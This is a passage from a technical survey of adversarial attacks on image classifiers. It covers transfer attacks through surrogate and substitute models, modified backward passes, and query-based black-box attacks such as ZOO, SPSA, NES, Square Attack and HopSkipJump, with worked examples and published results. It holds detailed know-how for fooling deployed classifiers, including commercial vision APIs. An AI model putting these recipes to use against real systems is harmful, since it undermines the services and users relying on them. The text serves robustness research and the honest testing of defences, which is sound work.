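1. For inputs near x, the surrogate mostly predicts the same labels as the target.
2. The surrogate's gradient leads from x towards a stretch of decision boundary (the surface where the predicted label changes) that lies in roughly the same place in both networks.
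3. The step is long enough to cross that boundary in the target.

If all three hold, the target mislabels x', the end point of the step. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to choose x', and the target only has to classify it, so the target's own gradient is irrelevant. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) likewise states that transfer depends solely on where the adversarial example lies relative to the two networks' decision boundaries. A target can be perfectly flat at x and along most of the path and still label x' differently from x.

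The saturated unit from the earlier example predicts class A when z = 400(x₁ − x₂) is positive. At x = (0.6, 0.5), z is 40 and the computed gradient is zero. An attacker might separately train a linear classifier that predicts A when the margin 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.6 is positive. At x this margin is 0.2, and its gradient shows that lowering x₁ and raising x₂ would reduce it.

A step of 0.045 leads to (0.555, 0.545), where the surrogate's margin is −0.025 but the target's z is still 4, so the step is too short to fool the target and fools only the surrogate. A step of 0.06 leads to (0.54, 0.56), where the target's z is −8 and both classifiers predict B.

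A different surrogate might predict A when x₁ + x₂ is above 1.05. It agrees with the target at and near x, but an attacker following its gradient would lower both values equally. A step of 0.06 then leads to (0.54, 0.44), which fools the surrogate but leaves the target's z unchanged at 40.

### Where the premises fail

Two networks can give the same labels to ordinary images but different labels to the altered images an attack produces. For example, an undefended classifier is a poor surrogate for the same classifier behind PixelDefend, because PixelDefend removes the perturbation from altered images while barely affecting the labels of clean ones.

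Two networks can both be accurate without sharing a decision boundary. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Adversarial examples of L2 length 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then altered two central pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and equal signs in the 7s. A linear classifier cannot use this pattern, but a quadratic one can multiply the two pixels and identify the digit from the sign of the product.

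Both classifiers were still easy to fool after training on the altered images. Ordinary gradient perturbations fooled the linear one, and changing the relation between the two central pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither perturbation transferred to the other classifier. The dataset is artificial, and it is unclear how many real datasets behave like this, but it is a counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples must transfer between any two accurate but fragile models.

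A perturbation can also be too small to transfer. In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues searched for adversarial examples only within the region around each image where the source network is exactly linear. They found one for 93% of test images, but only 17% of these examples fooled a second network, compared with 95% of examples made with a single full-length gradient step. The smaller perturbations probably only just cross the source network's decision boundary and don't reach the second network's boundary when it is slightly farther away.

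Attackers can therefore keep moving the input past the surrogate's decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner did this by raising their attack's confidence parameter, κ, so that the surrogate was strongly confident in the wrong label. The perturbation budget limits how far an attacker can move the input.

### Exact and approximate transfer

Dividing all logits by a positive constant makes transfer a certainty, because the decision boundaries of the copy and the original coincide.

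Even when adversarial examples transfer exactly, an attack may fail to find one. About 8% of images survived when Brendel and Bethge attacked a copy of their saturated ReLU network with a scaled-down readout layer. If they scaled the layer's biases along with its weights, transfer was exact, so the attack must have failed to find adversarial examples for those images on the copy.

Lowering the gain of hidden sigmoids changes the function the network computes, so the copy and the original disagree on some inputs. A perturbation that fools the copy fails on the original only if the perturbed input is one of them. Agreement on clean test images does not show how often this happens, because attacks produce inputs near decision boundaries, where a small shift in the boundary is most likely to change the label. The attacker has to test each adversarial example on the original, as Brendel and Bethge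 did.

| Surrogate | Labels compared with the target's | Does a success on the surrogate carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with all logits divided by a constant | Identical | Always |
| Copy with only the backward pass changed | Identical | Always |
| Copy with lower gain in hidden sigmoids | Usually the same | Has to be measured |
| Separately trained network | Often the same | Has to be measured |

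### Substitutes trained on the target's labels

The substitute attack of Papernot and colleagues shows how little the attacker needs to know. The attacker starts with a small set S of images and repeats three steps:

1. Ask the target for the label O(x) of each new image x in S.
2. Train the substitute F on the labelled images.
3. For each x in S, add the new image x + λ·sign(∇F_O(x)), where F_O is the substitute's output for the label that the target gave.

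The third step doubles the set and places the new images in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so that the attacker can use the next queries to find the target's boundaries. Random noise did not work as a source of new images. With λ = 0.1, 100 starting images grow to 6,400 in six rounds.

Papernot and colleagues first attacked a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, which labelled 94.97% of clean images correctly. They then attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using a logistic regression substitute and only 800 queries. All results are for FGSM with ε = 0.3.

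| Target | Substitute | Altered images misclassified by the target |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | Network, starting from 150 MNIST images | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | Network, starting from 100 digits drawn on a trackpad | 78.72% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | 96.19% |
| Google | Logistic regression | 88.94% |

These rates include the 5% to 8% of images that the targets misclassify without any attack. A substitute has to resemble the target around the images under attack, but it need not be a good classifier overall. The one that started from trackpad digits classified only 67% of MNIST test images correctly.

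Papernot and colleagues also attacked networks trained with defensive distillation at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when computed on the distilled networks themselves, but succeeded at every temperature when computed on an undistilled substitute. They suggested that distillation reduces the gradients near the training images, but that the substitute's gradients are not reduced. Softmax saturation explains this, because multiplying a network's logits by 100 can saturate the softmax but changes none of the labels, so a substitute trained only on labels cannot inherit the saturation.

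The target doesn't have to be differentiable, though a very irregular one is harder to imitate. With an improved method of choosing new images, the substitute networks gave the same labels as four kinds of classifier 84% to 89% of the time, but matched a decision tree only 61% of the time.

To explain the transfer, Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the substitutes' gradients with the signs of the target's. A statistical test for dependence gave scores between 61,403 and 88,813, against 596 for random signs. The agreement was strongest in the middle of the image, where the digits are. This is good evidence for a shared direction, but the score does not predict which substitute is best, since the substitute whose adversarial examples transferred most often had the lowest score.

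### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

If two networks had only one adversarial direction each, those directions would match only by chance. Tramèr and colleagues therefore counted how many directions at right angles to one another would fool a network.

To raise the linearised loss by at least γ, a perturbation of L2 length ε must have a cosine of at least α = γ/(ε‖∇L‖) with the gradient. The squares of these cosines sum to at most 1 across orthogonal directions, so at most 1/α² orthogonal directions can meet this condition. For α = 0.2, the limit is 25. Tramèr and colleagues proved that 1/α² directions can be found, once that number is rounded down and capped at the number of pixels, and they used the construction from their proof to find them.

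They tested it on MNIST with perturbations of L2 length 5, almost three times the average that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on an ordinary MNIST network.

| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Random mixtures that fool source / target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% / 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% / 63% |

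More than half of the directions transfer between the two fully connected networks, so the attacker does not need to find exactly the right one. Far fewer transfer between the two convolutional networks, so the precise choice of direction matters more.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart different networks' decision boundaries are. An undefended network's boundary was on average 1.64 away from an MNIST image in the adversarial direction. The average distance from that boundary to the boundary of a second undefended network was 0.32, and to that of an adversarially trained network 0.63. A perturbation of length 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27 should therefore usually be enough to fool the adversarially trained network too. They concluded that adversarial training had mostly damaged the gradient and left the boundary roughly where it was.

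The decision boundaries of different networks may lie close together because the networks learn from similar data. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s towards the average 7 and images of 7s towards the average 3, without using any network's gradient. A shift of L2 length 4 reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network was still 76% accurate, so this direction explains only part of the effect.

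*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) plotted the decision boundaries of several networks around one example image and found that they align very well. A related explanation, which *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) attributes to Ilyas and colleagues, is that networks trained for the same task rely on similar fragile features of the data.

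### Changing the backward pass through ReLU and max-pooling

An attacker can also improve a surrogate's gradient to make perturbations transfer better. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, introduced LinBP, which runs the forward pass as usual but treats the slope of each ReLU in the later layers as 1 on the backward pass. LinBP is a straight-through estimator applied to an undefended network.

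Some networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Setting every ReLU slope to 1 would make the gradient through the layer's weights too large compared with the gradient through the skip connection, so LinBP scales the gradient through the weights back to its original size.

The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03 and a VGG-19 network as the surrogate. I-FGSM repeats FGSM in small steps, like PGD without a random start.

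| Treatment of the later ReLUs | FGSM on the surrogate itself | FGSM, transferred to a wide ResNet | I-FGSM, transferred to a wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66.68% | 39.52% | 64.32% |
| Removed from both passes | 45.00% | 28.70% | 76.70% |
| Ignored on the backward pass only (LinBP) | 92.50% | 55.64% | 91.60% |

On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 0.05, LinBP raised I-FGSM's average success against five other networks from 38.64% to 75.53%.

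LinBP beats the exact gradient by 26 percentage points in the first column, which involves no transfer. The exact gradient leaves out inactive ReLUs that a larger step would switch on, so even an undefended network's gradient is slightly masked for a single-step attack. Guo and colleagues made the same connection when they suggested viewing LinBP as a case of BPDA.

This cannot fully explain the better transfer. Plain I-FGSM already fooled the surrogate on 99.96% of images, so its search did not lack information. Perhaps the pattern of active and inactive units is specific to one network, while the weights reflect more of what both networks have learned. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) offers another explanation, which is that LinBP's perturbations depend less on interactions (the extra effect of changing several pixels together).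 Its proof covers a simplified attack with infinitely small steps and no sign function or clipping.

In *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Tong and He (2023) tested more directly whether missing gradients hurt transfer. Adding random zeros to the gradient of a ResNet-50 made its perturbations transfer less well, but almost any damage to the gradient would do that. They found stronger evidence when they replaced zeros in the ReLU slopes with ones, which improved transfer more as they replaced more zeros. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so it blocks the gradient to all the others. Replacing about 30% of the zeros it creates worked best.

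Their Backward Propagation Attack, or BPA, uses smoother substitutes for both derivatives. For ReLU it uses the slope of SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU:

σ(z)·(1 + z(1 − σ(z)))

For max-pooling, it divides the gradient among the values in a window, giving each value v a share proportional to exp(t·v). With t = 10 and values of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the shares are 72%, 26%, 1% and 0.5%. Ordinary backpropagation would give the whole gradient to the first value.

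The table averages the success rates of PGD perturbations from a ResNet-50 against nine other ImageNet networks, with a budget of 8/255.

| Backward pass | Average success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.6% |
| LinBP | 29.3% |
| BPA, max-pooling only | 21.7% |
| BPA, ReLU only | 31.0% |
| BPA, both | 37.1% |

Most of BPA's lead over LinBP comes from how it handles max-pooling, even though a ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer. Making the target network predict a particular wrong label remained much harder than causing just any error. Against any of the nine target networks, ordinary PGD succeeded on at most 4.5% of images and BPA on at most 23.8%.

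BPA's ReLU rule is a poor choice for units that are far from switching on, because it uses SiLU's slope, which is slightly negative for inputs below about −1.28. For the inactive unit max(0, 400(x₂ − x₁)) with an input of −40, the slope is about −1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a sign-based attack would push the pixels the wrong way. LinBP gives the right direction. Wang and colleagues designed BPA for ordinary convolutional networks and note that it may not apply directly to transformers, which can lack both ReLU and max-pooling.

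### Averaging over mutated copies

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *MUTEN*, make their surrogates by altering several copies of the target network. In each copy, they randomly change between 1% and 4% of the weights or neurons in each layer, for example by adding noise, shuffling weights or switching neurons off. They favour copies that differ from one another, and then run an ordinary attack on the average gradient of the original and the altered copies. This needs no training, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of copies.

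Against a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using one mutant raised PGD's success rate by 32 percentage points, and using ten raised it by 43. The success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack fell by 9 points with one mutant but rose by 21 with ten. At very small budgets, MUTEN sometimes did no better than the plain attack, and sometimes did worse.

These gains partly reflect weak baselines. A 43-point improvement is possible only if plain PGD succeeded on at most 57% of images, whereas Gupta and Ajanthan's PGD, with 20 restarts, fooled an ordinary VGG-16 on every image at the same budget. Rescaling the logits might have achieved as much with far less computation.

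Mutation also cannot remove an obstacle that every copy shares, such as a rounding step in front of the network, which still blocks the gradient in all of them. Strong saturation can remain too. If a mutation changes the weights of the saturated unit from 400 and −400 to 404 and −396, the unit's input at (0.6, 0.5) is 44.4 instead of 40, and the computed gradient is still zero.

### Transfer results from 2025 and 2026

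Success rates depend heavily on the attack and on the pair of networks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same settings. The table gives success rates for perturbations computed on a ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

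| Attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over nearby points | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% |

Ten steps double the success rate on the surrogate but reduce it on every other network in the table. The extra steps seem to exploit details that only the surrogate has. Momentum counteracts this by adding each new gradient to a running total, and averaging the gradient over nearby points further reduces the effect of these details. Even with these changes, two thirds of the images fail to fool the vision transformer.

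How the surrogate was trained also matters. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) computed perturbations on four ordinary and four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and tested them on eight larger networks of each kind. Their attack also uses momentum and averages gradients over 20 darker versions of the image. The table gives the targets' average accuracy with a budget of 16/255, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

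| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Against adversarially trained targets, switching to an adversarially trained surrogate lowers the target's accuracy by 35 percentage points. Awad and colleagues attribute this to similar robust features in networks trained this way. The comparison between columns is less reliable because they chose the images at random. Errors that a target makes even on clean images therefore also lower its accuracy, and adversarially trained networks usually make more of these.

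An undefended surrogate can make an adversarially trained target look much safer than it is. Perturbations rarely transfer between some pairs of networks. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested transfer among eight classifiers for voting data and found a rate of 0.6% between a ResNet-20 and a VGG-16 that classifies images by comparing them with learned prototypes.

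## Attacks that avoid exact gradients

Gradient-free attacks query the target network with slightly different inputs and compare the outputs. An attacker can use them without a useful gradient or a surrogate whose perturbations transfer. They never backpropagate, so they can run on a network with a rounding step or a hard threshold. They also test every candidate on the target itself, so the attacker doesn't have to guess whether a perturbation will transfer, but this takes a large number of queries.

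### One pixel value at a time

Two queries are enough to estimate one derivative. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on the formula

ĝᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where f is the attack's loss, eᵢ is 1 for pixel value i and 0 for all others, and h is a small step (0.0001 in their experiments). Inception v3 takes images with 299 × 299 pixels and three colour channels, or 268,203 values, so one full gradient costs 536,406 queries. ZOO instead picks 128 values at random, estimates their derivatives with 256 queries and updates only those. For large images it also searches over a coarse 32 × 32 perturbation and enlarges it to full size.

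ZOO needs the probabilities of all classes. Its loss uses the difference between the logarithms of two class probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits: log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ. An attacker can therefore undo softmax saturation without seeing the logits, as long as the model returns its smallest probabilities unrounded.

On the small networks that Carlini and Wagner had attacked, ZOO succeeded on every image, with perturbations almost as small as those of their white-box attack (average L2 length 0.20 against 0.18 on CIFAR-10). It took 3.4 minutes per image, compared with 0.2 for the white-box attack. On Inception v3, with 384,000 queries per image, ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of images, and its perturbations were about three times as large as the white-box ones. Changing the network's classification of a bagel image to "grand piano" took about 3.9 million queries.

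A small h makes the estimate vulnerable to rounding error. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 differ by about 6 × 10⁻⁸. When f is a probability close to 1 and h = 0.0001, the smallest nonzero estimate is therefore about 0.0003, whereas backpropagation can represent far smaller gradients.

Chen and colleagues ran into a related problem. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they wrote each one as x = (1 + tanh w)/2 and searched over w. Many MNIST pixels are almost exactly black or white, where tanh is saturated. If a pixel is 10⁻⁶ below 1, changing w by 0.0001 changes the pixel by 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is lost to rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. The estimated gradients vanished, so for MNIST the researchers searched over the pixels directly and clipped them to the range from 0 to 1.

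### Random directions

Changing all the pixels at once gives some information about each of them from only two queries. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, is an optimisation method from 1992 that does this. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned it into an attack that repeats three steps:

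1. Draw n random patterns v₁ to vₙ, in which every entry is +1 or −1.
2. Estimate the gradient as g = (1/n) Σ vⱼ·[f(x + δvⱼ) − f(x − δvⱼ)] / 2δ.
3. Move x against g and project it back into the budget.

Here f is the margin, the correct class's logit minus the largest wrong one, which the attacker wants to lower. In the four-pixel classifier, its gradient is (2, −1, 3, −2). The slope along the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) is 2, and multiplying the pattern by this slope gives the estimate (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the wrong sign for the second and fourth pixels. For the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), the slope is 8 and the estimate is (8, −8, 8, −8). Averaging the estimates over all sixteen patterns gives exactly (2, −1, 3, −2), because the other pixels' contributions to each entry cancel.

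With a real image, the attacker can try only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns, so much of the noise in the gradient estimate remains. If the loss is roughly linear over the distance δ, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(n/(n + d)), where n is the number of patterns tried and d is the number of pixel values.

Natural evolution strategies, or NES, use normally distributed directions u instead of signs. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, derived their attack from the gradient of a loss F averaged over noise:

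∇E[F(x + σu)] = (1/σ)·E[F(x + σu)·u]

The right-hand side contains no derivative of F, so an attacker can estimate it from queries alone. The attack used σ = 0.001 and 25 pairs of queries per step, then took PGD steps with the estimated gradient. It was tested against Inception v3 on 1,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a randomly chosen wrong class as the target for each image. It succeeded on 99.2% of them with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps. By the formula above, each estimate had a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 with the true gradient. Such poor estimates are good enough because their errors are independent from step to step and mostly cancel, as they do when an attacker averages over a random defence.

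Uesato and colleagues compared the three methods on 100 ImageNet images with a budget of 2 brightness levels and up to 300 steps. The ResNet-50 they attacked was 75% accurate on clean images. The table gives its accuracy under attack.

| Derivative estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

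Using signs or normally distributed values for the directions makes almost no difference. ZOO looks worse here than it should because it ran without the shortcuts its developers designed for large images.

### SPSA against five defences

The comparison was preparation for testing defences that had resisted earlier attacks. Uesato and colleagues suspected that in four of five cases, all except adversarial training, the earlier attack had missed existing adversarial examples. They used gradients where available, and SPSA where they were not or as a check. They ran SPSA with δ = 0.01, 8,192 patterns per step and up to 100 steps, which allows about 1.6 million queries per image. They tested each defence on 1,000 random test images, except PixelDefend, which was so slow that they used 100.

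| Defence | Data and budget | Accuracy under the earlier attack | New attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 levels | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| Denoising network | ImageNet, 2 levels | 75% | PGD through the whole system | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 levels | 36% | Gradients averaged over the randomness | 1% |
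| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 47% (PGD) | SPSA | 51% |

SPSA broke only the first two defences. Ordinary PGD was enough to break the denoising network, which had won a competition for defences, because the network was fully differentiable. Its designers' "white-box" test had used perturbations computed on the classifier without the denoiser.

The PixelDefend result agrees closely with that of Athalye and colleagues, who reduced accuracy to 9% by skipping the defence on the backward pass. The agreement is partly luck, since an accuracy measured on 100 images has a standard error of about three percentage points, and Uesato and colleagues wrote their own version of the defence. Still, two unrelated methods both showed that most of the apparent robustness was not real. Uesato and colleagues also warned that a longer search might find more adversarial examples, because the computation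 needed to run PixelDefend hinders the attacker.

On the adversarially trained network, SPSA was weaker than PGD, and it succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images. The researchers took this as support for PGD as a nearly optimal attack on such networks, but called it far from conclusive. Because SPSA was the weaker attack, its failure to find many new adversarial examples is modest evidence at best.

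### SPSA as a routine check

Later studies have used SPSA to look for masking in their own results. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022), for example, examined training methods that give some images more weight than others. These methods tended not to improve accuracy under SPSA, and the researchers concluded that the methods' apparent gains came from obfuscated gradients.

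In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) applied the check to two kinds of model that are not neural networks. A kernel machine scores an input by adding up its similarities to the training examples, each with a learned weight. A random feature classifier approximates a kernel machine with less computation by passing random combinations of the pixels through wave-like functions. The researchers attacked both with two versions of PGD and repeated the tests with SPSA.

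They found no evidence of masking except in random feature classifiers based on the Laplacian kernel, where SPSA reduced accuracy substantially further than the gradient attacks did. These classifiers had kept high accuracy under gradient attacks even at very large budgets, which should raise suspicion in any model. In otherwise similar classifiers based on the Gaussian kernel, SPSA was consistently weaker than PGD.

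Yadav and colleagues attribute the difference to the random frequencies of the waves. The Laplacian kernel draws them from a distribution that produces some extremely high values. A short calculation supports this. For a single wave cos(ωx), the finite difference is

[cos(ω(x + δ)) − cos(ω(x − δ))] / 2δ = −ω sin(ωx) · sin(ωδ)/(ωδ)

The first factor on the right is the exact derivative, and the second shrinks it when the frequency ω is high. The slope can reach 10 for a wave of frequency 10 and 10,000 for one of frequency 10,000, so the fast wave dominates the exact gradient even though it doesn't help predict the output a short distance away. With δ = 0.01, the finite difference leaves the slow wave's slope almost unchanged and reduces the fast wave's slope to at most 100.

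The check can miss saturation of the softmax because every attack in the study used the cross-entropy loss. If the softmax saturates, SPSA and PGD both lose their signal, so comparing their results cannot expose the problem. Some of the results are striking enough to warrant a further test with a logit loss. For example, on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, a Gaussian kernel classifier without adversarial training kept 73.4% accuracy at a budget of 40/255, while an adversarially trained convolutional network kept 28.0%.

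### Search radius and gain

A finite-difference step can span a small irregularity but still be too short to reach the edge of a flat region. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, point out that many robust training methods create a sharp-edged plateau around each image, which makes the slope hard to find with either numerical estimates or backpropagation.

At x = (0.6, 0.5), the sigmoid in the saturated unit σ(400(x₁ − x₂)) has an input of 40. An attacker who sees only the unit's output can estimate the slope by changing x₁ in both directions and comparing the outputs. Changing x₁ by ±0.01 gives sigmoid inputs of 44 and 36. In 32-bit arithmetic, both outputs round to 1, so the estimated slope is zero. Changing x₁ by ±0.15 gives sigmoid inputs of 100 and −20, with outputs of 1 and almost 0, so the estimated slope is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The same test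 on x₂ gives −3.3. The attacker therefore lowers x₁ and raises x₂, and a step of 0.06 reaches (0.54, 0.56), which the unit assigns to class B. The ±0.15 changes exceed a perturbation budget of 0.06, but only the final x has to stay within it.

Widening the probe has the same effect as blurring the function. The finite difference with radius δ is exactly the derivative of the average of f between x − δ and x + δ. Lowering a sigmoid's gain is also a kind of blurring. Let H(z) be a hard step, equal to 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let n be logistic noise of scale 1/g, which by definition means that P(n ≤ t) = σ(gt). Then

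E[H(z + n)] = P(n > −z) = 1 − σ(−gz) = σ(gz)

A sigmoid of gain g is therefore a hard step averaged over logistic noise of scale 1/g. Its slope at z is the probability density at the noise value that moves z exactly to the threshold. At gain 1, noise moves an input of 40 across the threshold with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. At gain 0.05, the noise is twenty times as wide and the probability is 12%, so the lower-gain copy has a usable slope there.

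The identity is exact for one unit but only approximate for a deep network. Lowering the gain averages each unit separately and passes those averages to the next layer, whereas querying with noisy inputs averages the output of the whole network. The earlier network predicts A when σ(z₁) + σ(z₂) is above 1.5. With both inputs at 40, lowering the gain to 0.01 changed the copy's label to B. If the units are instead hard steps and the same random noise, of scale 100, is added to both inputs, both units switch on together 60% of the time, so the noisy network usually predicts A.

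The two methods also differ greatly in how far they can shift a unit's input when there are many pixels. Suppose a unit has 784 weights of equal size w, and an FGSM step of 0.1 per pixel shifts its input by 78.4w, just enough to flip it. A random sign pattern of size δ typically shifts the input by only 28δw. Even with δ = 0.5, half the full range of a pixel, only about one pair of queries in 50 million would flip the unit. Backpropagation through the lower-gain copy doesn't depend on chance, because it uses the weights to find the direction.

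SPSA could still break JPEG compression because the flat parts of a rounding function are narrow. If a defence rounds pixels to the nearest tenth, two probes 0.1 apart always round to neighbouring tenths. A finite difference with δ = 0.05 then gives a slope of exactly 1, the value the straight-through estimator uses. On a plateau wider than the search radius, every query returns the same score, so more queries at that radius do not help.

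### Random search on scores

An attacker can also do without any estimate of the slope. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, proposed an attack that changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs the scores of all classes and tries to reduce the correct class's lead. The maximum-norm version works as follows:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering each colour channel by ε at random.
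2. Pick a random square and reset every pixel in it to its original value plus or minus ε, choosing one sign per colour channel.
3. Query the target. Keep the change if the correct class's lead has shrunk, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with squares that become smaller on a fixed schedule, and stop at the first wrong label.

With 10,000 queries, the area of the squares halves eight times. If they start at 5% of a 32 × 32 image, the first ones are 7 pixels wide, and after 2,000 queries the attack changes single pixels. On ImageNet, the attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack of its type.

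Every candidate changes every pixel by the full budget, except where the pixel is clipped at black or white, so the attack searches much farther from the image than finite-difference methods with small steps do. That probably helps explain why it did so much better than gradient attacks on the masked TRADES network.

Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the attack as "not affected by gradient masking", which is too strong. The attack does not use the gradient, but it needs a score that changes. For example, with a budget of 0.06, the search on the earlier saturated unit might start at (0.66, 0.44), where the unit's input is 88. Switching the sign of either pixel's change lowers the input to 40, but the output still rounds to 1, so the attack undoes the switch. It can never reach (0.54, 0.56), which requires both switches. From any of the other three corners, it succeeds immediately or after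 one switch, so restarting would help here.

Their convergence proof has a similar limit. It shows that, for smooth functions, a variant of the attack approaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. On a plateau, the gradient is already close to zero at the starting point.

### Attacks that see only the label

Attacks that use only the predicted label avoid the problem of a flat score. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts with a large perturbation that already succeeds and makes it smaller:

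1. Start from an image that the target already mislabels, such as random noise, or for a targeted attack any image of the target class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original image the same.
3. Take a small step towards the original image.
4. Keep the new image if the target still mislabels it, and otherwise return to the previous one.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. If the decision boundary is nearly flat on the scale of the sideways steps, about half of them should leave the input misclassified. A much lower share means the steps are too long.

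On the saturated unit, an attacker might start at (0.1, 0.5), which belongs to class B, and move towards the original input at (0.6, 0.5). The attacker reaches the boundary at (0.5, 0.5), a distance of 0.1 from the original. Sideways steps along the boundary then lead to (0.55, 0.55), the closest boundary point to the original, at a distance of 0.07. The unit's outputs of almost exactly 0 and 1 don't hinder the attack, because the attacker uses only the label.

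The same holds for a softmax saturated by large logits, as in defensive distillation. With the same random numbers, the attack would take the same steps on the saturated network as on a rescaled copy. Brendel and colleagues report that their attack breaks defensive distillation. On undefended networks, it also found perturbations about as small as those from gradient attacks. For a ResNet-50, the median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, another gradient attack.

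HopSkipJump, a later label-only attack, replaces the random walk with an estimated direction. From a point on the boundary, the attacker tries many small random changes, adds up those that produce a wrong label and subtracts those that do not. The sum points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the region of wrong labels. The attacker moves that way, then returns to the boundary by binary search between the new point and the original image. At (0.5, 0.5) in the example, a change gives class B if it raises x₂ more than x₁, so the sum points towards lower x₁ and higher x₂.

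Binary searches use many queries, since ten queries locate the boundary only to within a thousandth of the starting interval. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions without locating the boundary exactly. The attacker tries both directions at the same distance, and if only one fools the target, that direction is better.

Ilyas and colleagues instead estimated scores from labels. They added small uniform noise to an image many times and used the share of copies that received the desired label as a substitute for that label's probability. This again averages a hard step over noise. The noise changed each pixel by at most 0.001, so the score is informative only very close to the boundary. The attack therefore also starts from an image of the target class and moves gradually towards the original.

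Their experiments measure how much harder an attack becomes when the attacker has less information. All three attacks below targeted the same network with the same perturbation budget of 0.05, but the label-only attack was tested on 100 images and the other two on 1,000.

| What the target returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
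| Top label only | 90% | about 2.7 million |

One commercial image classifier charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 if the classifier returned full probabilities and about $6,500 if it returned only labels. An attack for the case in between, where the classifier returns confidence scores for only a few labels, made Google Cloud Vision label a photograph of skiers as a dog.

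### Lower gain or more queries

Lowering the gain and querying the target suit different attackers, because lowering the gain requires the weights and knowledge of which units are saturated. One forward and one backward pass through the lowered-gain copy give a complete direction, whereas the query attacks, in their published settings, use far more computation for each direction.

| Method | Access | Cost of one direction |
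|---|---|---|
| Lower-gain copy | Weights and architecture | One forward and one backward pass |
| NES | Probabilities | 50 queries |
| SPSA, as used to test defences | Logits | 16,384 queries |
| NES with noisy labels | Labels | 2,500 queries |

With either approach, a success on the unmodified target proves that an adversarial example exists and that any earlier attack that failed on that image missed it. Either masking or poor tuning can cause such a failure. The lower-gain copy gives better evidence of the cause than SPSA does. If changing only the gain makes the same FGSM step succeed, the slope of the sigmoids was very probably the obstacle. SPSA could succeed because saturation, rounding or fast oscillations had hindered the earlier attack, or simply because it used a better loss.

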